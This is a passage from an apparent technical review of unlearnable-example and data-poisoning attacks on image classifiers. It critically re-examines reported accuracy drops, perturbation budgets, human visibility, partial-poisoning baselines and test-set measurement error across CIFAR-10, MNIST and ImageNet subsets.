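If FUSE has a threshold on these datasets, it is below 2/255. The corrected drop on CIFAR-10 is already 0.99 at that budget, which is a quarter of the standard one. Cai and colleagues conclude that a larger ε consistently makes the attack stronger, which is true if lower accuracy is always better. By the random-guessing standard, the best CIFAR-10 result is at 4/255, and larger budgets only push accuracy further below chance. The budget mattered more when Cai and colleagues filtered fine detail out of the images before training, with accuracy falling from 15.53% at 2/255 to 9.12% at 32/255.

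The MNIST and CIFAR-10 thresholds come from different attacks, DeepConfuse (2019) and FUSE (2026), and different victim models, so it would be wrong to treat them as properties of the datasets.

### CUDA with and without a limit

The attack in *CUDA* (2023), short for Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets, blurs each training image with a filter that depends on its class, so the network can learn which filter goes with which label. The filter is a small grid of weights, and each pixel of the blurred image is a weighted sum of its neighbours. The attacker sets one randomly chosen weight to 1 and draws the others at random between 0 and a number called the blur parameter, then divides the blurred image by its largest value to keep all pixels in range. A higher blur parameter means a stronger blur, but the attack doesn't limit how much an individual pixel can change.

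In practice the pixels move a long way. Liu and colleagues put the average change on CIFAR-10 at about 21.87/255, already well over the 8/255 that other attacks may not exceed at any pixel. In *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), the average CUDA perturbation has an L2 length at least 3.8 times that of the other datasets compared. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version with every change clipped to 8/255:

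| Training | Clean set (%) | Original CUDA (%) | Clipped CUDA (%) | Corrected drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random flips and crops | 91.45 | 24.74 | 87.45 | 0.82 and 0.05 |
| Without them | 83.93 | 10.35 | 65.47 | 1.00 and 0.25 |

With standard flips and crops during training, clipping reduced the raw drop in test accuracy from 67 points to 4, so the original result depended on large perturbations.

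Clipping is a harsh test, though, because the result is no longer a blur by one fixed filter. A blur changes pixels most where neighbouring pixels differ, as along the outline of an object, and clipping cuts those changes to 8/255 while leaving the smaller ones intact. An attacker who had to stay within 8/255 could lower the blur parameter instead, and might do more damage that way. So the 87.45% doesn't prove that class-wise filters can't work within the usual budget.

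Other comparisons still include CUDA, evidently at its original strength. Wang and colleagues, who again used the official code, list it in the same row of their table as attacks with a limit of 8/255. They report 25.48% for CUDA, close to the unclipped result of Liu and colleagues.

### Random noise as a control

An attack that takes hours to compute should do more damage than a crude one of the same size. In the crudest class-wise attack, which needs no surrogate or optimisation, the attacker draws one random pattern per class, in effect by flipping a coin for each pixel, scales it to the budget and adds it to every image in the class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried this at 8/255. The table compares it with some optimised attacks, again in per cent. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small patches.

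| Training data | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 94.37 | 84.99 | 74.14 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 29.66 | 1.30 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49 | 12.19 | 1.72 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 25.39 | 8.11 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 7.96 | 31.33 | 5.93 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 32.67 | not tested |

Random noise reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to chance. Of the ten other attacks tested, only Targeted Adversarial Poisoning reduced it further. In another experiment, patterns of just four coloured squares per class reduced accuracy to 10.32%.

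This works because the patterns give the network an easy shortcut. Suppose the attacker makes a pattern for each class by moving each of the 3,072 numbers in an image up or down by 8/255 at random. A network can look for a pattern by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the image and adding up the results. If the image carries that pattern, the pattern contributes 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.02, to the sum. If the image carries another class's pattern, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and the contribution is typically within about 0.05 of zero. The picture itself adds some noise, but usually not enough to hide a difference this large. Any set of these patterns therefore works, provided that no two classes share one. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the random patterns alone, it classified them all correctly, compared with 54% for clean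 CIFAR-10 images.

How well a perturbation predicts the label affects test accuracy more than its size does. Liu and colleagues' attack, PIL, optimises its perturbations for two goals: making the image uninformative to a linear classifier and making the perturbation predict the label. With the same budget of 8/255, test accuracy was 90.71% when only the first goal was used, about the same as after clean training, and 13.12% when only the second was used.

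Liu and colleagues also added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images. A network trained on PIL images predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, whatever the picture showed. For REM, a variant of the error-minimising attack, this happened only 17.97% of the time, so a simple pattern that works on any picture can't explain every attack. An attack can also work without linearly separable perturbations. AR, which generates its patterns with an autoregressive formula, reduced accuracy to 13.77% in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, although a linear classifier classified only 39.58% of its perturbations correctly.

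Against a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, then, an optimised attack has almost no advantage over random noise if the aim is chance-level accuracy. The advantage is clearer against a ViT, where random noise left accuracy at 29.66% and the optimised class-wise attack lowered it to 12.19%. It is also clearer on larger photographs. Wang and colleagues tested URP, a random baseline that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2021. On CIFAR-10, URP came seventh of thirteen attacks, with an accuracy of 17.89%. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs, it left accuracy at 55.28%, against 6.78% for DUNE. URP ran with its default settings, so its perturbations may not have been the same size as DUNE's, but a gap of 48 points is hard to attribute to chance.

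An optimised attack may be harder to undo than random noise, or leave fewer useful features in the network, but the drop in test accuracy doesn't measure either advantage. Papers that claim a benefit from optimisation should at least report the drop for random class-wise noise with the same perturbation budget, dataset and training recipe.

### Whether people can see the change

The usual reason given for choosing 8/255 is that people can't see changes that small. Most papers on unlearnable examples support this claim with image-quality formulas rather than tests with human viewers.

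The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the size of a perturbation in decibels. It equals 20 × log₁₀(1/r), where r is the root-mean-square change, an average that gives large changes more weight. Liu and colleagues treat a PSNR above 30 as a sign of high quality. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 gives 30.07, and smaller changes give more, so every perturbation within the 8/255 budget passes this test.

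PSNR is more useful for showing how much of its budget an attack uses. PIL has a PSNR of 30.2, equivalent to a typical change of 7.9/255, so it uses nearly all of its budget. FUSE has the same nominal budget but a PSNR of 39.35, which corresponds to less than 3/255. The original CUDA has a PSNR of 18.8, or about 29/255. DUNE adds a colour shift to its pixel-level perturbation. Wang and colleagues penalise that shift if the PSNR falls below 20, which would allow a typical change of 25.5/255, though two other similarity conditions may impose a tighter limit. The 8/255 in their settings therefore doesn't limit DUNE's total perturbation.

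Quality formulas can also give conflicting results. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Liu and colleagues look for values above 0.95. In *DiffUE* (2026), the best method on a set of face photographs reached a PSNR of 32.4, which passes the PSNR test, but its SSIM of 0.814 is clearly too low.

Studies with human viewers are more direct, but the recent ones tested perturbations made for other purposes, such as fooling a finished model, so they are evidence only about visibility. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers trying to pick out the altered version of face photographs did no better than chance at 4/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew that some images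 contained perturbations spotted 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also misjudged more of the clean images at 8/255, which suggests that much of the 27.4% was guesswork.

A test in the same work shows that the budget is a poor measure of visibility, since attacks with identical budgets looked very different. Ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Because they had to choose half the images, these percentages only show how visible the attacks were relative to each other.

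Some researchers evidently consider a perturbation of 8/255 easy to see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people, and the survey's introduction used an image at 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed picture and one at 1/255 as its example of a subtle change. Changes made by attacks without any norm limit are even easier to see. *SCOOTER* (2025) found from more than 30,000 ratings that people easily tell such images from authentic ones, even where earlier papers had called the changes imperceptible.

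On this evidence, a perturbation of 4/255 can be invisible in a photograph, while whether people notice one of 8/255 depends on the pattern, the picture and how closely they look. Someone who holds the whole dataset can also reveal a class-wise pattern by averaging all the images of a class, which blurs the objects together and leaves the shared pattern visible. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could make out the patterns of LSP and OPS this way, though not clearly.

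Saving the images also changes the perturbation slightly. Attack programs calculate with fractions, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, so a change of 3.4 becomes 3. Rounding shifts each number by at most 0.5. At a budget of 8/255, that is a sixteenth of the budget, and because 8 is a whole number, rounding can't push a perturbation over the limit. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts exactly 8 isn't altered at all. At 2/255, rounding can shift a number by a quarter of the budget, and changes smaller than 0.5 disappear. This holds for lossless formats such as PNG, but JPEG compression alters the pixels much more.

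## How the share of altered images changes the result

In almost every experiment described so far, the attacker altered the whole training set. Earlier research on poisoning assumed a weaker attacker, who could add some bad examples to someone else's data but couldn't change the rest. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did a lot of damage with a single added example in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012).

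### A few bad examples

A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The boundary's position depends only on the training examples near it or on the wrong side of it, so one badly placed example can move it. Biggio and colleagues trained such a classifier on 100 MNIST images to tell two digits apart, for example 7 and 1. Their attacker adds a copy of a 7 labelled as a 1, then changes its pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss on 500 other images. In example runs on three pairs of digits, adding one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An image making up about 1% of the training set therefore lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, more than a fifth of the gap between the classifier's original accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing. The results varied widely when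 they repeated the attack on random training sets with more added images, probably because the sets were so small.

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, attacked a linear classifier for all ten digits. They trained it on 1,000 images and added up to 60 mislabelled ones, less than 6% of the enlarged set. Averaged over ten random splits of the data, the error rate almost doubled. If the error starts low, this can still be a modest drop in accuracy, as a rise from 10% to 20% would lower accuracy by only 10 points. In a test on spam filters trained on 100 emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error to 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a very small neural network.

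Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) explain in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that these methods were hard to extend to deep networks because they either worked only on convex models or optimised the added examples one at a time, which takes far too long for a large network. Flipping labels takes less computation but had little effect on neural networks. Lu and colleagues instead trained a network to produce tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once.

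The early attacks lowered test accuracy far more per altered image than unlearnable examples do, but under easier conditions. The attackers could use wrong labels and make visible changes, and the classifiers in the 2012 and 2017 digit experiments trained on at most 1,000 clean examples.

Adding images is also different from altering them. If an attacker adds r bad images for every clean one, the bad share is r/(1 + r). Doubling the size of the training set brings that share to only 50%, and no number of additions brings it to 100%, because all the clean images stay in the set. An attacker who alters images in place removes a clean image each time, and can remove them all. Lu and colleagues say this difference seems minor but can greatly affect how an attack performs. In the usual objective for unlearnable examples, the victim model trains only on altered images, so the attacker doesn't need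 to find perturbations that still work when clean images are present.

### When a tenth of the images stay clean

If the attacker leaves even a tenth of the images unaltered, most of the drop disappears. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on versions of CIFAR-10 with 10% to 90% of the images replaced by perturbed ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for eight attacks. SEP, or Self-Ensemble Protection, makes its perturbations with several snapshots of one network, saved at different points in its training. The last two columns cover the case where 90% of the images were altered. They give the accuracy of a network trained on the clean tenth alone, and how much higher the accuracy was for the network trained on the mixed set.

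| Attack | 100% altered | 50% altered | 90% altered | Clean tenth alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 24.82 | 89.45 | 70.37 | 69.36 | +1.01 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 89.61 | 71.49 | 70.04 | +1.45 |
| LSP | 23.92 | 88.74 | 74.30 | 71.12 | +3.18 |
| PIL | 12.77 | 89.73 | 74.81 | 68.78 | +6.03 |
| REM | 23.24 | 89.03 | 74.86 | 70.05 | +4.81 |
| AR | 17.57 | 90.62 | 79.55 | 77.96 | +1.59 |
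| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 19.11 | 89.79 | 80.40 | 71.08 | +9.32 |
| SEP | 8.94 | 90.01 | 82.47 | 77.96 | +4.51 |

The same network reached 92.11% accuracy on the full clean set. With half the images altered, every attack left accuracy within 3.4 percentage points of that. With 90% altered, accuracy was still between 70% and 82%.

Huang and colleagues gave the likely reason in 2021: a network can do well on a fraction of CIFAR-10, and the altered images contribute little beyond that. Checking this requires a second baseline, the same network trained only on the images that the attacker left clean. The accuracy drop then splits into two parts:

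> accuracy drop = (full clean set − clean remainder) + (clean remainder − mixed set)

Each name stands for the test accuracy after training on that set. The first bracket is the drop in accuracy from having fewer clean images, which would also occur if the attacker deleted the rest. The second bracket is the effect of the altered images, which is positive if they lower accuracy and negative if they raise it.

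With PIL applied to 90% of the images, test accuracy falls from 92.11% to 74.81%, a drop of 17.30 points. Losing 45,000 clean images lowered accuracy by 23.33 points, and adding their perturbed versions raised it by 6.03. Deleting the images would therefore have done more damage than perturbing them, though the total drop alone might suggest that the perturbations were moderately successful.

It is less certain how much the altered images helped. Liu and colleagues also report 76.97% for the same PIL mixture, presumably from another run. The clean-tenth accuracies in the table involve no attack, so they should differ only by chance, yet they range from 68.78% to 77.96%. Differences of a few points between attacks therefore mean little.

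The length of training may matter too. With 60% of the images altered, Liu and colleagues give two accuracies for training on only the remaining 20,000 clean images. The lower, 84.21%, apparently comes from training without resampling, with 60% fewer weight updates than on the mixed set. For the higher, 88.56%, they resampled the clean images to bring the set back to its original size, so the number of updates was the same as on the mixed set. Training on the mixed set gave 88.43%, so the altered images helped by 4.2 points compared with the lower baseline and hurt by 0.1 compared with the higher one. Some or all of the help at 90% altered may likewise come from longer training, not from anything the network learned from the altered images.

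Liu and colleagues also found that adding 45,000 PIL images to 5,000 clean ones raised accuracy less than adding another 5,000 clean images would have. On average, each perturbed image was therefore worth less than a ninth of a clean one.

### Two models for every share

Two papers from 2026 make this comparison across a range of shares, following a protocol from earlier work, including that of Huang and colleagues. Cai and colleagues train two models for each share of altered images, one on the mixed set and one on only the clean images in it. They use the difference in test accuracy to measure what the first model learned from the altered images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *When Priors Backfire*, but their victim model starts from weights already trained on ImageNet, which makes many older attacks much weaker. Their attack, BAIT, is designed for such pretrained models.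 It optimises the pattern for one class, such as "truck", so that adding it to a picture of something else makes the network classify the picture as "truck".

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. TUE stands for Transferable Unlearnable Examples. The left half is from Cai and colleagues and the right half from Li and colleagues.

| Share altered | Clean remainder | FUSE | LSP | Clean remainder, pretrained | BAIT, pretrained | TUE, pretrained |
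|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.01 | 94.79 | 95.70 | 83.13 | 83.06 | 83.87 |
| 30% | 93.10 | 93.64 | 93.79 | 82.20 | 81.67 | 83.81 |
| 50% | 92.42 | 92.28 | 92.91 | 80.02 | 81.11 | 83.54 |
| 70% | 86.44 | 85.38 | 88.93 | 76.96 | 78.13 | 83.39 |
| 90% | 82.64 | 82.93 | 85.73 | 67.57 | 71.88 | 82.97 |
| 100% | none | 9.41 | 13.54 | none | 14.40 | 82.72 |

In the left half, networks trained on the mixed sets are about as accurate as networks trained on only the clean images in those sets. Removing half the clean images lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and removing 90% lowers it by about 12. With FUSE, accuracy falls from 82.93% to 9.41% when the share of altered images rises from 90% to 100%. The perturbations are no stronger at 100%, but the network no longer has any clean images to learn from.

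When TUE altered 90% of the images, the pretrained network scored 15.4 points higher than when it trained on only the clean 10%, so it evidently learned a great deal from the altered images. With 10% altered, the results for TUE and BAIT are less than a point apart, even though TUE barely works on this network and BAIT works well. A test with a small share of altered images can't distinguish a good attack from a bad one, because the network learns enough from the clean images in either case.

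Li and colleagues point out that BAIT lowered accuracy slightly below that from training on the clean remainder alone, by 0.07, 0.03 and 0.53 points with 10%, 20% and 30% of images altered. Differences this small could easily come from the random seeds, even in five-run averages, so they may not show real harm from a minority of images. FUSE fell further below the clean remainder, by 1.06 points at 70% altered, but Cai and colleagues drew no conclusion from this. From 40% upwards, BAIT's altered images improved accuracy over the clean remainder, by 4.3 points at 90%.

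The clean-remainder baseline also has to come from the same experiment as the mixed-set result. For a randomly initialised ResNet18 trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues got 82.64%, while the seven baselines from Liu and colleagues average about 71%. Comparing FUSE's 82.93% with that average instead of with 82.64% would turn a difference of 0.3 points into one of about 12.

### Why the altered images seem to do so little

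Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these results. Suppose the attacker has altered a share α of the training images. Let g be the gradient of the average loss on the clean images, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let h be the same for the altered images. One training step changes the weights by −η[(1 − α)g + αh], where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the clean images changes by

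> −η [(1 − α) g·g + α g·h]

The product g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. It is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are at right angles. The g·g term is the progress on clean images that comes from training on the clean images themselves, and the g·h term is what the altered images add to or subtract from that progress.

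The theorem assumes that the two gradients are orthogonal throughout training. The g·h term is then zero, and each step lowers the clean loss as much as a step on clean images alone would with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − α. When 90% of the images are altered, each step lowers the clean loss by a tenth as much. But a pass through the mixed set has ten times as many steps as a pass through the clean images alone, so the two effects roughly cancel and the altered images neither help nor hinder training.

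To check the assumption, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Some of their averages per epoch are:

| Attack | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 0.649 | −0.117 | −0.000 | 0.125 | −0.001 |
| LSP | 0.695 | 0.205 | −0.090 | −0.014 | −0.093 |
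| PIL | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.276 | 0.120 | −0.082 |
| NTGA | 0.669 | 0.991 | 0.425 | 0.226 | −0.062 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.055 | −0.017 |
| AR | 0.725 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.971 | −0.039 |

The gradients are close to orthogonal by epoch 10, as Liu and colleagues say, but they are far from orthogonal early in training. All eight attacks start between 0.62 and 0.73, and five of them are at 0.99 or more after one epoch. AR stays above 0.97 until epoch 4. The assumption is stated for all weights encountered during training, so it is false for these attacks.

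The early gradient cosines are mostly positive, so training on the altered images should help the network with the clean ones. This fits the mixed sets' small advantage over the clean remainder alone. But the cosines don't predict which attacks' images help most. AR's gradients stayed aligned the longest, yet its altered images added only 1.59 points of test accuracy at a 90% share, compared with 6.03 for PIL.

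The measurement also doesn't quite match the theorem, because it compares clean images with altered copies of the same images, whereas the clean and altered images in a mixed set are different pictures. The networks were apparently trained on fully altered sets too, and a network that ends at 13% accuracy passes through different weights during training from one that ends at 75%.

Even a cosine close to zero can matter if most of the images are altered. If g and h have the same length, progress on the clean images is proportional to (1 − α) + α × cosine. For α = 0.9 and PIL's cosine of −0.082, that is 0.026, compared with 0.1 for a cosine of zero, so the altered images would cancel about three quarters of the progress. By epoch 10, h is probably much shorter than g, because the network has already fitted the altured images. In that case, the altered images are harmless because their gradient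 is short, not because it is nearly perpendicular to g.

The theorem also covers only one step at a time. The altered images still move the weights, so the resulting network differs from one trained on the clean images alone. Liu and colleagues' own results are good evidence of this. With half the images altered by PIL, the network got 89.73% on ordinary test images, slightly better than the 87.69% from the clean half alone. They then shifted every number in the test images by 1/255 in the direction that raised the network's loss. Accuracy fell to 45.33% for the network trained on the mixed set and 59.69% for the one trained on the clean half. All eight attacks made networks more fragile in this way, which the accuracy drop on clean test images doesn't measure.

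### Altering a single class

The result depends more on which classes the altered images belong to than on their share of the training set. Altering a random 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 has almost no effect. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the birds, which also make up 10% of the training set, the network's predictions for clean test images of birds were almost random, but it remained accurate on the other nine classes. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy on an altered class fell to nearly 0%.

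Reporting only overall accuracy can make a complete failure on one class look like a weak attack on all of them. If a network has 92% accuracy on each of ten equally sized classes and then gets every bird wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 9.2 points, to 82.8%.

The unaltered training images explain this result too. They include no birds, so a network trained only on them would never answer "bird". An accuracy near 0% on birds means that the network learned nothing from the altered birds that helped it recognize unaltered ones. Cai and colleagues also found that the network labels birds as other animals or objects but rarely labels anything else as a bird. A shortcut would produce this pattern, since no clean test image carries the perturbation added to the birds.

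Attackers who use wrong labels can also target one class. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make their digit classifier read 8s as 3s. When less than 4% of the training examples were bad, the error rate for 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the other digits were largely unaffected. Since about a tenth of the digits are 8s, this lowers overall accuracy by only about 3 points.

### A scraper with several sources

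The drop measured with every image altered is a reasonable forecast for someone who trains only on the altered dataset with a similar recipe, but it is little use for predicting the result when that dataset is mixed with others. PIL lowers accuracy by 79 points when every image is altered. However, a scraper who adds 45,000 PIL images to 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images should expect roughly the accuracy that the clean images would give alone, perhaps a little more, even without working out which images are altered.

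Whether the attack has then failed depends on the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues say that if 70% of the images are protected, the network should do as well as if it had trained only on the other 30%. By this standard, an owner can succeed even though accuracy stays high. A saboteur needs a network trained on the mixed set to do clearly worse than one trained only on the clean images, and none of these attacks reliably caused that. The largest shortfall Liu and colleagues report is 2.65 points, for REM at 60% altered. In the same series, the clean-only network did worse with 50% of the images than with 40%, so a shortfall of that size is probably noise.

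The ranking of attacks at 100% also does not hold at lower shares. When Liu and colleagues tested eight attacks, SEP left the lowest accuracy with 100% of images altered and the highest with 90% altered. The error-minimising attack and NTGA left the two highest accuracies at 100% and the two lowest at 90%. Part of this reversal is due to chance, because SEP's clean-only baseline was also unusually high. In the results of Cai and colleagues, however, FUSE left the lowest accuracy at both shares.

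All these mixtures combine clean and altered images chosen at random from the same dataset. A real scraper's clean images may show different subjects or come from different cameras, which would make them a poorer substitute for the altered ones. The selfie example is closer to the single-class experiments, because each person is a class when a network is trained to recognise people by name. Someone who has altered every available photo of themselves may be as hard to recognise as the birds were, but a few unaltered photos in a friend's album would weaken that protection.

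## How the dataset and the subset shape the result

Nearly all the results on partly altered training sets come from CIFAR-10. The same attack can look much stronger or weaker on another dataset, partly because it works differently there and partly because accuracy can be measured more precisely on some datasets than on others.

A test set is a sample of the pictures a network might be given, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If a network labels a share p of all such pictures correctly, its accuracy on n random pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy is within two standard errors of p. The table gives the standard error at an accuracy of 50%, where it is largest.

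| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Value of one test image (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | up to 130,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
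| Bulbul and jellyfish | 2 | 2,600 | 100 | 1 | 5.0 |

Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. Researchers normally test on the official validation images for both Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100.

### MNIST

Almost any classifier does well on MNIST. Trained on clean data, Yuan and Wu's fully connected network reached 96.26% and their small convolutional network 99.49%. On CIFAR-10, the same two architectures reached 49.57% and 78.12%. Accuracy before an attack is therefore nearly the same across networks on MNIST, which makes raw drops easy to compare between them.

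MNIST digits are unusual images because most of their pixels are close to black or white. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 lets a black pixel rise to about 77 and a white one fall to about 178 on the 0–255 scale. Those ranges don't overlap, so a person can still read the digit, and a program could undo much of the perturbation by rounding every pixel to black or white. In a photograph, the values in between carry the detail, and changes of 77 steps would ruin it. The plain background of a digit also helps the attacker because it has almost no variation to obscure an added pattern, whereas the leaves in a photo of a tree vary by more than a faint pattern does.

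A large drop on MNIST is a poor predictor of the drop on photographs. When Yuan and Wu tested DeepConfuse on fully connected networks, accuracy fell from 96.26% to 15.48% on MNIST, from 49.57% to 32.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.60% to 90.80% on two-class ImageNet. As fractions of the original accuracy above chance, these drops are 0.94, 0.43 and 0.02. The perturbation budgets can't explain this order, since the budget for ImageNet was three times as large as for CIFAR-10.

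Their own attack, NTGA, shows a similar gap. Against the fully connected network, the version that worked best on MNIST (t = 512) lowered accuracy by 95 points on MNIST but by only 5.6 on two-class ImageNet. The version that worked best on CIFAR-10 (t = 4096) lowered accuracy on two-class ImageNet by 2.8 points. Someone who tuned the attack on MNIST or CIFAR-10 would have chosen a setting that was nearly useless on two-class ImageNet.

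### CIFAR-10: near-duplicates and wrong labels

With 10,000 test images, sampling error is small compared with the drops that most attacks cause. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) puts the 95% confidence interval at about ±0.6 points for an accuracy of 90%. For PIL's drop of 79 points, the interval is less than a point either way. Sampling error matters more when comparing attacks. PIL left accuracy at 12.77% and DUNE at 13.26%, a difference of 49 test images. A different sample of test images could easily produce that gap, even without the differences in random seeds and training recipes.

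The test set also contains near-duplicates of training images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) counts 286 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and 39 duplicates within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. A ResNet-110, a deeper relative of ResNet18, made no mistakes on those 286 images but had an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counts two images as near-duplicates if they show the same object in the same pose, and finds about 800 in the test set, or 8%.

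Even the higher count of near-duplicates makes little difference to the clean control's accuracy. If a network gets 93% overall and labels all 800 near-duplicates correctly, its accuracy on the other 9,200 images is (93 − 8)/0.92, or 92.4%, which is 0.6 points lower.

The effect on the victim model is less certain. Its training copy of the picture carries a perturbation, but a network that has memorised the picture might still classify the clean test version correctly. At the extreme, PIL's victim model would have got all 800 right, and its accuracy on the remaining images would be 5.2% instead of 12.77%. The raw drop on those images would be 86 points instead of 79. So near-duplicates can't make a weak attack look strong, but they could change the order of attacks that end up within a few points of chance. Retesting without the near-duplicates would show whether they do, and it requires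 no new training.

CIFAR-100 has more near-duplicates, with 891 test images that closely match an image in the training set. The ResNet-110's error rate was 2.9% on these images and 26.1% on the whole test set, so the near-duplicates raise its overall accuracy by about 2 points.

Wrong labels in the test set hide part of the damage an attack does. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a network that recognises the cat gets no credit, so test accuracy doesn't fall when an attack destroys that ability. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and finds 2,916 errors, or about 6%, in ImageNet's validation set. With 3.3% wrong labels, a true drop of 80 points would be measured as about 77. The same paper found that removing or correcting the wrong labels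 didn't change the ranking of models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Those models had not been attacked, but the calculation above suggests that wrong labels matter little when the drop is 50 points or more.

### Bulbuls, jellyfish and 100 test images

Feng and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on only 100 pictures, so each picture accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. For a single run, the standard error is about 3 points at their clean accuracy of 88.5% and 5 points at their perturbed accuracy of 54.2%. If the two errors are independent, the drop of 34.3 points has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval from roughly 23 to 46 points. The attack clearly lowered accuracy, but the upper end of that interval is twice the lower end.

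Averaging over ten runs, as Feng and colleagues did, removes only part of this error. If every run uses the same 100 pictures, an unusually hard picture tends to lower the accuracy in every run. Averaging helps only to the extent that the runs get different pictures wrong. It is also unclear whether the victim model learned anything, because 54.2% is so close to the accuracy that guessing would give.

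Yuan and Wu used the same two classes, and each of their two-class accuracies is an average over five runs on the small test set of 100 images. Each average therefore covers 500 answers, and one answer changes it by 0.2 points. Every two-class accuracy in their two main tables is a multiple of 0.2 except 78.53%, which five runs on 100 images can't produce. Some differences in these tables come from very few answers. For example, DenseNet121 scored 98.40% after clean training and 98.80% after training on one version of the attack, an apparent improvement of two answers in 500.

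The choice of classes makes the task easy. Photographs of bulbuls usually show a bird among branches, while jellyfish usually float in blue or dark water, so the background colour may be enough to tell most of them apart. Yuan and Wu's fully connected network, which isn't told which pixels are neighbours, got 91.60% on this pair. A harder pair, such as two songbirds, could give a larger or a smaller drop. The natural differences between the classes would be less obvious relative to the perturbations, but a network trained on clean data would probably also be less accurate, which would leave less room for a drop.

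The control's accuracy on this pair depends heavily on the network. It was 88.5% for Feng and colleagues' small convolutional network and 99.80% for Yuan and Wu's ResNet18. An attack that reduced both networks to the chance level of 50% would cause a raw drop of 38.5 points for the first and 49.8 for the second.

### Several datasets called ImageNet-100

The 100-class subset has a much larger test set, but researchers don't always use the same pictures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the first 100 classes of ImageNet, as did *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* and *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). In ImageNet's standard order, these classes are all animals, including many species of bird and snake, so the network has to tell similar-looking animals apart. Liu and colleagues downloaded a ready-made 100-class version from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing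 site.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a collection of code for running and comparing availability attacks, uses another pre-processed download. According to its instructions, users can instead extract ImageNet-100 from the full ImageNet, with a slight difference in sample size. A few missing pictures can hardly affect a drop of 60 points, but a different choice of classes could matter more because it changes how hard the clean task is. Reported clean accuracies for ResNet18 on ImageNet-100 include 69.13% in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, 66.00% from Liu and colleagues and 63.42% in *SoK*. The training recipes also differ, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the spread is due to the classes.

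Clean accuracy varies far more with the choice of network. Liu and colleagues trained five architectures on their version, with these results:

| Network | Clean set (%) | PIL (%) | Raw drop (points) | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 36.04 | 1.36 | 34.68 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | 66.00 | 2.26 | 63.74 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.20 | 2.26 | 68.94 | 0.98 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.26 | 2.20 | 69.06 | 0.98 |
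| DenseNet-121 | 76.98 | 3.14 | 73.84 | 0.97 |

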